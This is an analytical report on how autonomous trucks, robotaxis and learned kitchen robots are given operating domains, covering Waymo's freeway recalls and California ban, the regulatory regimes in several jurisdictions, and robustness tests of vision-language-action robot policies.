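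A robotaxi company that cancels an evening's rides because of a bad forecast loses only that evening's fares, but a freight company like Aurora has promised its customers delivery times. Aurora therefore has a stronger commercial reason to expand its domain to more hours and weather conditions, and a stronger temptation to do it too soon.

Driving at night is harder, even on the same routes. Aurora's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, doesn't need daylight, but cameras do worse in the dark. A loaded truck at highway speed needs a long distance to stop, so its sensors have to detect someone walking beside a broken-down car early enough for the truck to brake or change lanes.

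*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that the trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026. Even if none of those miles had involved an injury crash, the 3/n rule would only exclude rates above about 6.8 injury crashes per million miles. If a quarter of the miles were at night, the limit for night driving would be about 27 per million. A record this short can't by itself justify adding each new condition.

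Aurora also took a step back a few weeks after its 2025 launch, when it put an observer in the driver's seat because PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked for one, not because of how the trucks had driven. The system still did the driving. In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of driverless trucks. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that Aurora's production partner, Roush, aimed to be building them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. The number of trucks may now grow much faster than the list of conditions in which they are permitted to drive.

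### Tesla's order of steps

Tesla instead began by selling car owners Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance feature they can use over a very wide domain as long as they watch the road and take over when necessary. It's now removing the human from its own robotaxis, place by place.

In early 2026 Tesla was expanding its robotaxi service with Model Y cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Centrum.cz. On 3 September it added more than 40 Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a steering wheel or pedals, in limited parts of Austin. By mid-September driverless Teslas had also launched in Florida, according to KTNV's *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas*. In October some Model Ys still carried safety monitors, and Tesla planned to take the Cybercab to Dallas in November, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026).

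Reports differ on the size of the Cybercab fleet, and the smaller figure is more likely. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) put it at about 1,000. Clubic's account, which agrees with Centrum.cz, was a few dozen cars in mid-September, with 2,500 planned by the following year.

NHTSA has two inquiries into Tesla under way. The first, which began on 4 September, is mainly about the vehicle's design and examines how Tesla determined that the Cybercab meets safety standards written for cars with manual controls. Tesla has until 30 October to respond. On 9 October, NHTSA confirmed that it was also reviewing claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*. The evidence so far is thin, consisting of one report to the agency, three on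 social media and some videos. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

Tesla's order has advantages because owners pay for the cars and drive them in far more places than a company could afford to send its own staff. The system encounters many more unusual junctions, odd signs and spells of bad weather than it would if Tesla had started in one suburb of Phoenix, and it does so long before Tesla has to decide where to run it without a driver.

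A supervised record measures the car and the person together. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to correct it about once a year, and might reasonably think it nearly perfect. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would make 15 such mistakes a day with nobody there to correct them. Owners also prevent some errors that Tesla would need to count, for example by slowing down near a school before the car has clearly failed to.

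Waymo, a Tesla competitor, makes a similar argument. In a list of AI lessons, it called developing driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", which Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* interpreted as a rebuke to Tesla. The list's author, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI alone isn't enough to deploy cars safely at scale. Supervised miles, however many, therefore can't replace a separate test of the car driving unsupervised in each place, though neither point shows that Tesla's order can't work.

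In practice, the two companies operate more alike than their strategies suggest. Tesla also runs its driverless cars in a few cities, and it started the Cybercab in limited areas of one of them. An important difference is how easily each company can reverse a step. After the freeway incidents, Waymo went back to testing with specialists behind the wheel. Tesla could do the same with a Model Y, but a Cybercab has no steering wheel for a monitor to use, and its passenger has only an emergency button that stops the car and calls an operator. Because going back a stage is much harder without controls, removing them calls for more evidence beforehand than removing the driver does.

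### Is city-by-city growth too slow and costly?

Critics of expanding city by city argue that it is too slow and too expensive, and that it produces cars that work only on the streets they were prepared for.

City-by-city growth is slow compared with a software update, but it is no longer too slow for a company to build a large business. Waymo opened driverless service in only three cities between 2020 and 2024, then in ten between January and September 2026. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in early 2026, according to UA.News. Even at ten cities a year, Waymo would need until about 2035 to reach 100 American cities, and it would initially serve only part of each. New countries also take longer to prepare. Waymo hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028.

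It is harder to test the charge of overfitting, which is that a system has learned the details of particular places instead of how to drive. Waymo's shorter preparation times and fairly similar crash rates across its five analysed areas suggest that much of the driving skill carries over. But this evidence comes from the company, and Waymo still maps a new city before it launches there, so the results show only that the system works in a new place once it has a new map.

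Roadworks come closest to a natural test of whether the cars depend too much on their maps, because roadworks make the map wrong. Waymo's cars have entered closed freeway lanes, and construction on Colfax Avenue in Denver has also caused them trouble, according to Axios. Too much dependence on maps could explain this, but so equally could a failure to recognise cones or a bad rule for choosing a way around them, and Waymo hasn't published enough about the causes to tell which. The companies could settle much of this by reporting, for each new city, how often specialists take over and how often cars ask for remote assistance, and how both change over the first year.

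Cost is the hardest part to judge, because Waymo doesn't publish what it spends on opening a city. It has to pay for mapping, specialists, depots, chargers, cleaning and training for the fire service. Some of this isn't ready when the cars arrive. In San Diego County, Waymo's vehicles have been occupying public charging stations, the Los Angeles Times reported. If preparing a city cost $20 million and each ride left $2 after running costs, Waymo would need 10 million rides there to recover the money. That would take almost four years at 50,000 rides a week and almost twenty at 10,000. Whether growing this way makes economic sense depends mainly on the preparation cost, the margin per ride and the number of rides. Investors have been willing to wait. Waymo raised $16 billion in February, according to CNA's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*.

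Aurora has to disclose more because it is a listed company. It lost $234 million in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $3 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). Its managers expect annualized revenue to reach $80 million by the end of the year, nearly seven times the third-quarter rate, and the fleet to grow from about 200 trucks to 1,000 during 2027. They don't expect positive cash flow until 2028. Most of the loss probably comes from developing the technology, which Aurora would have to pay for however it expanded, so the loss isn't good evidence against growing route by route. But it does put pressure on Aurora to add trucks, routes and conditions quickly, while its safety record is still short.

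## How regulators approve, restrict and withdraw domains

Regulators can limit how quickly an operator expands. In California, an operator needs permission from two state agencies before it can charge for driverless rides on a new street.

### California's two approvals

The DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and must approve both the original domain and any larger area. It issues a permit if the application is complete and the DMV is satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death.

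The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers in those cars. Huneycutt explains in the commission's August 2026 letter to Waymo that it concentrates on the passengers' ride and leaves oversight of the driving to the DMV. The company must submit a passenger safety plan that explains, for example, how riders identify the right car, how they reach a support agent and what happens if a hostile person approaches. The plan must also work for riders who are blind or have limited mobility.

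The commission itself rules on a company's first application. Later changes go to its staff, who only check whether the revised plan meets the existing rules. Waymo has been through the process four times:

| Area | DMV approval | Application to the commission | Approval of paid rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the application | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
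| Part of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| Much more of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

The commission took eight months to decide on the first application, and its staff took six to eight weeks on each of the next two. The fourth took more than six months, and Waymo had waited more than two months after the DMV's approval before submitting it. On 1 May 2026, staff asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and rider safety during major disruptions. Waymo replied two weeks later with a description of its incident teams and procedures, and staff approved the plan three months after that.

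### San Diego's objection

The commission received 29 letters in support of the 2026 expansion and two protests against it, both from San Diego. One protest came from the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis. MTS feared that stalled Waymos would block streets and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether driverless services operate there. Its taxi advisory committee asked the commission to reject the application.

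Commission staff ruled that the protests did not raise valid grounds for objecting to this kind of application, because they reopened questions the commission had settled when it created the permits. Staff did not decide whether any of MTS's claims were correct. They referred road safety to the DMV, and local control and competition with taxis to a separate proceeding on driverless car policy. Waymo had argued in its reply that the commission had already refused to give cities a veto, which would have created a patchwork of local rules.

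The risk of a patchwork is a good argument against a veto. California has more than 480 cities, and many trips cross several of them. If each could refuse, a domain could have gaps that cars would have to drive around, and a city might refuse to protect its taxi trade. But addressing MTS's concern about the tracks doesn't require a veto. The state could, for example, require operators to keep cars from waiting on trolley crossings, or to move a stalled car off the tracks within a set time. MTS knows better than either state agency where such rules are needed, but the approval process gave it no way to obtain them.

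After disabled Waymos contributed to severe congestion on the Fourth of July, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie called on state regulators to write rules for robotaxis during large events and emergencies, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Lurie also supports Representative Kevin Mullin's bill in Congress, which would require companies to communicate better with first responders and local officials.

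Local officials have one direct power over where the cars drive. Under a state law passed in 2024, an emergency response official can send an emergency geofencing message, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for as long as the official specifies. This lets a fire chief clear an area without asking the DMV to change a permit. The message works only on cars that can still move, so it would not have helped much with those stuck in the San Francisco power cut.

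### What the DMV asks to see

The geofencing duty is part of a wider revision of the California DMV's regulations, which the agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Manufacturers must now submit a comprehensive description of their safety case, including how the evidence supports the argument. They don't have to submit all of the evidence, which the DMV says may be "highly technical and voluminous". Each manufacturer names the standards and methods it used. The regulations don't prescribe a single safety standard because the DMV recognises none that covers an entire automated driving system.

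This gives the DMV more information than a list of roads and weather would. Still, a reviewer who reads only a description will have trouble finding the mistakes in it. The DMV therefore also relies on information it gets after approval. Manufacturers must report operating data monthly or quarterly, and the DMV can demand information about particular incidents.

The revision also ends the requirement that test operators report every disengagement, meaning every time the system or the test driver switched off automated driving. The DMV concluded that these counts gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Operators will instead report cases in which a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. This should exclude many uninformative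 reports, but the definition may be too narrow. If a car with no faulty parts steers towards a closed lane and the test driver takes over, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned.

For heavy trucks, the DMV sets part of the domain itself. Driverless trucks may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres and fuel stations. The aim is to keep the trucks out of neighbourhoods and school zones. The DMV first proposed that companies list every such road and route in advance, but dropped the idea after companies said the lists would be too burdensome to maintain as they grew.

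### The freeway case: from launch to recall

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). At first, only riders who had opted in to new features could take them. The cars used the same software and sensors as on city streets, and Waymo prepared them for freeways with additional closed-course tests and simulations. If a car needed to pull over, it would try to leave the freeway and stop on a nearby road.

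*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In each, a car drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in a Waymo that month, told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs and police in the distance. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and its Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth-generation driving system and able to use freeways without a driver.

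Waymo attributed the defect to either or both of two faults. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might put too much weight on avoiding another hazard and enter the zone to get away from it. Better recognition of cones would not correct the second fault.

The software remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance for cars that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June.

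Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, according to the filing. News reports put the return more than a month later because they were describing public rides. Holt reported that public rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow. Waymo probably spent the weeks in between driving on freeways without public riders, which would explain the gap.

### From the new incidents to the ban

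In September, Waymo added freeway rides in Austin. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. During the same period, on 5 November, three cars drove into the closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame.

On 6 November, another Waymo tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. During a traffic break, police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back everyone behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which the car briefly goes onto the shoulder to overtake and an officer swerves in front to slow it down.

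That same day, Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation so that its cars would encounter fewer closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes closed for construction and marked with cones, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report.

The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day. The DMV did not announce the ban publicly until 17 November.

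The DMV only added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Testing with a person at the wheel needs a different permit, so Waymo could say that its specialists would keep testing on freeways.

On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation system, apparently the entire fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

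### Why the summer remedy did not hold

Waymo tried three times to solve the problem while keeping its cars on freeways, and each time more cars entered closed lanes:

| Waymo's measure | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| April: better awareness of freeway closures and response to them | 18 May: seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes |
| June: new software, better information on planned closures, more remote assistance | 1 October to 6 November: eight incidents in closed lanes |
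| 6 November: narrower scope of operation | 9 November: three cars entered coned-off lanes |

The June software may still have helped. The first recall filing lists 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the second lists 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. If Waymo drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn period, the rate per mile more than halved, but Waymo hasn't published the mileage, so outsiders can't check. None of the autumn incidents involved a collision or an injury. But workers on foot in a closed lane rely on traffic staying out, so a remedy that only halves the rate is not good enough.

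The federal recall system is poorly suited to detecting this kind of failure. NHTSA does not approve a car's domain in advance. Its letter on the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), only acknowledges Waymo's notice and lists the company's duties. These include eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones, which mainly track how many vehicles have received the fix. Tracking repairs makes sense for a faulty airbag, because replacing the part usually removes the danger. By the same measure, Waymo's recall was complete on 29 June, when the last car received the software, though nobody outside the company had to confirm that the cars now stayed out of construction zones.

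Waymo's remedy for passing stopped school buses is in doubt, as is the freeway remedy. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update had worked. Most of the violations it is examining took place after Waymo said the update was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

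The DMV's condition for lifting the ban is closer to what is needed, because it requires proof that the cars can handle such situations. But the DMV has not said publicly how much evidence it wants, and a small sample can mislead.

Suppose Waymo's specialists took cars past 300 freeway closures without a wrong entry. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of wrong entries could still be as high as one in 100, or one a day for a fleet that met 100 closures a day. To rule out more than one a month for that fleet, Waymo would need about 9,000 closures without a wrong entry. Those closures would also have to include the different ways a lane can close, because the cars have failed at ramp signs, at rows of cones and behind a police car, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

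### Is a freeway ban the right boundary?

Waymo's cars have trouble with temporary instructions that override the normal use of the road, on freeways and elsewhere. On the day Waymo filed the second freeway recall, it filed another for junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision on 8 May, in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo completed the software update for this recall on 6 November.

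Road type is therefore a rough proxy for the ability that failed. The ban can also make trips longer and more expensive by keeping riders on surface streets, as Engadget notes.

A more precise limit would keep the cars out of closed lanes but let them use the rest of the freeway. Waymo tried something close to this on 6 November, and it failed within three days. Such a limit requires knowing where the closures are. Planned closures can be mapped, but crews move cones during the night and police close lanes without notice. The car then has to recognise the closure itself, which is the ability in question.

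A freeway, by contrast, has a fixed location, so a geofence can enforce the ban and outsiders can easily check compliance. The coarse boundary was therefore a reasonable choice for an emergency order. It would be a much weaker long-term rule, because Waymo could comply without solving the underlying problem.

The DMV could reopen freeways in stages, starting with stretches and hours without planned roadworks. It could also require a report each time a car wrongly enters a closed lane on any road, so that it can track this failure beyond freeways.

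The DMV also acted quickly, issuing the order six days after the Burlingame incident, whereas Waymo's last expansion took almost nine months from the DMV's approval to the first day it could charge for rides. It is sensible to restrict faster than to expand, because the DMV can lift a mistaken restriction later, while a mistaken expansion may injure someone before it is corrected. The DMV also had a milder option than in 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. Regulators can act sooner when they can remove part of a domain, since they don't have to shut down a whole service on uncertain evidence.

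### UN, EU, German and British rules

California lets the manufacturer propose nearly the whole domain and then gives one agency the power to cut it back. Other places divide these roles differently:

| Rules | Who defines the domain | Who can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer, within limits the DMV sets for some vehicles | The DMV; emergency officials, for a limited time |
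| UN Regulation No. 157 | The regulation sets the road type and top speed; the manufacturer sets the rest | The national authority that approved the vehicle type |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer, for uses the regulation permits | The approval authority; member states, through their traffic and transport rules |
| Germany | The manufacturer for the vehicle; its keeper proposes the operating area | The federal vehicle authority; the authority that approved the area |
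| Britain | The authorisation specifies locations and circumstances, based on the company's application | The Secretary of State for Transport |

Operators can also narrow their own operations under any of these rules, as Waymo did outside California.

#### UN and EU: approving a type of vehicle

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It allows them only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The top speed was 60 kilometres per hour when the regulation took effect in 2021 and rose to 130 in 2023, which widened the permitted domain for every manufacturer at once. A manufacturer may set tighter limits, for example on weather, and must show that the system recognises those limits.

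A national authority approves each type of vehicle, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept that approval. The authority can withdraw its approval if the vehicles stop meeting the requirements. The United States does not take part in this mutual recognition. The UN's vehicle forum has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which relies more on a manufacturer's safety case and less on a fixed type of road.

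A rule that restricts cars by road type has the same weakness as the California ban. Motorways have roadworks too, so a car can encounter cones and closed lanes without leaving the kind of road the regulation allows. Regulation No. 157 reduces the risk by requiring a person who is ready to take over, but a robotaxi has nobody to do that.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers driverless vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a predefined area, driverless journeys between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated parking in predefined car parks. The manufacturer describes the domain and demonstrates that the system is safe in it, and a national approval authority assesses the evidence. The approval applies to the vehicle, but member states still decide how such vehicles may circulate on their roads and be used in local transport, so an approved robotaxi isn't automatically allowed to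 operate in every European city.

#### Germany: approving the place separately

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires separate approvals for the vehicle and the area where it operates. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) first grants an operating permit for the vehicle. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, then applies for approval of a defined operating area, meaning a particular set of public roads. The responsible authority, in most cases one designated by the state, decides whether the vehicle is suitable for those roads.

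This division follows the distinction between a design domain and a target operational domain. The KBA examines what the manufacturer designed the vehicle to handle, and the area authority examines the conditions it will meet in a particular place. If a vehicle kept driving into closed lanes, the area authority could remove roads with major works from the operating area while the KBA dealt with the software.

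The drawback is that each expansion takes more work. A company that wanted to cover all of Germany would need area approvals from authorities across the country, even if the vehicle hardly changed. A state authority may also lack the expertise to judge a driving system, and so depend on documents from the KBA and the manufacturer.

#### Britain: national authorisation and local consent

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a national authorisation specifies the domain. It identifies the feature that drives the vehicle and the locations and circumstances in which that feature may be used. To be authorised, the vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, so a minister could remove motorways from it, much as the DMV did with freeways. The government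 planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how readily ministers will use these powers.

The Act gives local bodies the kind of say that San Diego wanted, where MTS could only protest. It creates a separate permit for automated passenger services, and a service that resembles a taxi or minicab needs consent from the taxi licensing authority in each area where it operates. In London, the authority that could refuse consent is Transport for London, which also runs the buses.

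Consent applies to the passenger service, not the technology, so a licensing authority could keep out a robotaxi company but not a privately owned car with an authorised self-driving feature. Requiring consent also creates the kind of patchwork that California wanted to avoid, because one authority may agree and the next refuse, even if the streets on both sides of the boundary are equally easy to drive.

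## What a bounded domain means for a learned robot

The permits and approvals for driverless cars all cover one job, driving. A robot in a kitchen might wipe a table, carry a glass and open an oven within ten minutes, and the people around it can ask for something new at any time.

Many such robots now run on a learned policy, commonly one that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026, *SAFECAST*). Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet. They then train it on demonstrations, many of them recorded while a person steered the robot through a task, so that it outputs the movements a demonstrator would have made. The robot carries out a short sequence of movements, takes new camera images, and repeats the cycle. OpenVLA, an openly available policy, was trained on more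 than 900,000 demonstrations, according to *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026). Developers don't write rules for what counts as a cup or how hard to grip one. The robot's abilities depend on its training data, and nobody can determine their limits by inspecting the finished network.

### A sample domain for a kitchen robot

Suppose a company wants to run a robot with wheels and one arm in an office kitchen. This is what its domain might look like, with invented limits:

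| Entry | Permitted | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | The kitchen and the corridor to the store room | Map |
| Surfaces | Two worktops, the table and the dishwasher racks, but not the hob | Map, until somebody moves the furniture |
| Objects | Crockery, blunt cutlery and closed containers up to 2 kg; nothing sharp or above 50 °C | Cameras, a heat sensor and a force sensor in the wrist |
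| Tasks | Clearing the table, loading the dishwasher, wiping surfaces | A check on the instruction |
| People | Adults may be in the room, but the arm stops if anyone comes within 1 metre | Cameras and distance sensors |
| Force | Up to 50 newtons at the gripper, about the weight of 5 kg | Motor controller |
| Speed | 0.5 metres per second for the wheels, 0.25 for the hand | Motor controller |
| Supervision | Weekdays from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., with a remote assistant on duty | Clock, staff rota and data connection |

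A map can enforce limits only on rooms and fixed surfaces. If someone puts a hot pan on a permitted worktop, the worktop is still permitted, but the map doesn't show that the pan isn't.

Force and speed limits are the most reliable, because the motor controller can enforce them whatever movements the policy outputs. But they don't determine on their own how badly the robot can hurt someone. Fifty newtons spread over 5 square centimetres of flat plastic is a firm push. The same force produces 500 times the pressure through a knife tip that touches 1 square millimetre of skin. A safe force limit therefore depends on which objects the robot handles, and the robot needs perception to identify them.

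Software can easily compare each instruction with a list of permitted tasks before the robot moves, but this only partly enforces the tasks row. "Clear the table" would pass the check even if there were a bread knife, an excluded object, on the table. The check also doesn't stop the robot from carrying out a different task from the one it was given.

A maker could work out these rows by tracing the events that lead to each hazard and attaching measurable conditions to them, as Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance did for automated parking. If the hazard is that the robot scalds someone, the events might be that it lifts hot liquid, a person comes within reach and its grip slips. The conditions are then the temperature of the liquid, the distance to the nearest person and the speed of the hand. From this analysis, the maker could also derive a conditional limit, such as letting the robot carry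 hot dishes only when the room is empty.

### Farm and aviation domains

The ISO taxonomy for roads has no branch for tasks. This is also a problem for farm machinery, because a harvester drives in order to cut crops. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) adds a category called "process" for the work itself. Each process has a starting state, a trigger and an end state. For example, when the cutter bar passes, the crop's height drops from 70 centimetres to 20.

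This category is necessary because farm machines change the field as they work. A kitchen robot also changes its surroundings. If its domain excludes wet floors, mopping the floor takes it outside that domain, even when it mops correctly.

Felske and colleagues work through the example of a tractor that loosens soil. They start with a domain of all the fields in Europe, compare it with imagined scenes, and narrow it to one tractor model pulling one implement, on German fields with a slope of up to 10% and at least 50 metres of visibility. They also exclude people who are two metres tall or more, because the imagined detector might mistake them for trees. No farmer could enforce that limit, because a tall person can walk into the field at any time, and the tractor would then have to recognise someone its detector might miss. Similarly, their harvesting example first allows people in the field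 only inside vehicles, but then has to include people on foot because nobody can reliably keep them out.

These are examples on paper, and some of the researchers work for the farm machinery maker CLAAS. They are evidence that engineers can describe farm work in this form, but not that the machines would be safe. Felske and colleagues also review similar descriptions from other fields, including mining guidance that covers dust, darkness and reversing vehicles, and a NATO model that estimates how likely a vehicle is to cross a given piece of ground.

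The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, also uses the term. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA gives the learned component a design domain separate from the operating conditions of the whole system. It asks for the range of each parameter and the distribution of its values, much as Wiesbrock does for trains. The separation would suit a kitchen robot, whose wheels might work well in a dim corridor where its arm, controlled by a learned policy, should not pick anything up.

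### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A car's domain needs no list of tasks, but a kitchen robot that handles 15 verbs, 60 objects and 12 places could receive 10,800 different instructions, even before anyone combines two of them. The range of tasks is partly the maker's choice. A general-purpose robot has an open-ended set of tasks, but a maker can start with a robot that only loads dishwashers. That robot's task would be about as fixed as a car's, and the maker could test it much more thoroughly.

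Rooms also vary more than roads. A stop sign looks much the same in Phoenix as in Atlanta, and road authorities publish rules for lanes and signals, but no authority sets rules for where an office keeps its cups. Some rooms are standardized, though. A hotel chain may have thousands of nearly identical rooms, and a fast-food company can build every kitchen to the same plan. Roads, in turn, are not standard in construction zones, where Waymo's cars repeatedly made mistakes.

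The most important difference for safety between cars and robots is contact. A car should touch almost nothing except the road, so a collision nearly always means something went wrong, and Waymo can base its safety record on collision counts. A kitchen robot touches hundreds of objects an hour on purpose, so its maker can't treat all contact as failure and has to distinguish a firm grip on a jar from a firm grip on a finger. Robots that carry trays along hospital corridors or film pipes for inspection can avoid contact almost as strictly as cars do, so much of the template for cars applies to them directly.

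Finally, there is no human injury rate to compare the robot with, as there is for cars. Hospitals record some burns, but nobody records how often people lift hot pans, so the rate of burns per lift is unknown. Workplaces are a partial exception. American employers record injuries and hours worked, and the government publishes injury rates for whole industries. These could serve as a rough baseline for a warehouse robot, but they don't cover single tasks. If a fleet of kitchen robots worked 10,000 hours without injuring anyone, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on their injury rate at 3 per 10,000 hours, but nobody could say whether that was better or worse than a person's rate.

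### Stopping a car, an arm and a walking robot

The fallback for a car is to stop, preferably out of the traffic. A robot may need to do several things before stopping makes anyone safer:

| Machine | Stable without power? | Main danger after a sudden stop | Better way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Yes | Other vehicles hit it or can't get past | Leave the traffic lane first |
| Arm on wheels | Usually | It pins someone's hand or drops what it holds | Ease the pressure, put the object down, then cut the power |
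| Walking robot | No | It falls on somebody | Put the object down, move away from people, then kneel or sit under power |

Many robot arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off. This stops the arm from collapsing, but if the arm has just trapped a hand against a cupboard, the hand stays trapped. A gripper that opens when the power fails will drop a pan it is holding, but one that stays closed won't release a trapped finger. The designer has to choose one in advance, and either choice will be wrong for some tasks.

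A two-legged robot that balances actively needs power just to stay upright. As a rough model, treat it as a stiff pole of length L that tips over from its base. The top reaches the floor at a speed of

v = √(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.5 metres tall, that is 6.6 metres per second, or about 24 kilometres an hour. A real robot would probably fold at the joints and land differently, but 60 kilograms of metal would still be falling towards anyone beside it. An off switch therefore can't serve as its safe stop. The robot has to stay powered and balanced while it lowers itself, which requires the same motors and sensors that may have caused the emergency. Four-legged robots have less of a problem because their bodies are lower and they can fold their legs under them.

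Every fallback is riskier when the robot is holding something hot. To put down a pan of boiling water, the robot has to find a clear, heatproof surface and reach it without carrying the pan over anyone. If it uses the learned policy for this, the fallback depends on the component that may be failing. Brettin and colleagues propose a separate fallback system for remote driving, and that rule works well here too. The maker could exclude hot pans until a simple separate program can always return one to a mat at a known position. For walking robots, the maker could also require people to stay farther away than the robot is tall.

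### How learned policies fail when conditions change

Researchers have tested how much a change in the room, the robot or the instruction affects a learned policy. Most of this work uses simulation. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten policies that had learned LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and changed one kind of condition at a time. These are the success rates of two of them. One is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, and the other is OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA:

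| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Object positions, extra objects | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Starting position of the arm | 6.6% | 37.2% |

Lighting affected these two policies much less than the position of a camera or the arm did, although someone writing a domain by analogy with cars would probably start with lighting. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an even larger difference for a policy called w²VLA, which lost 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

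Fei and colleagues attribute the tolerance of lighting changes to the camera on the robot's wrist, which sees the object from close up. When they blacked out the other camera, several policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. Policies without a wrist camera often lost more than 60 points when the lighting changed. The wrist camera is therefore the one to protect. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated test, found that success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position, while policies tolerated movement of the external camera better.

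Operators can easily keep a camera in position by bolting it down and having the robot check it against a printed marker every morning. A robot's domain should therefore include the condition of the robot itself, which the road taxonomies mostly leave out.

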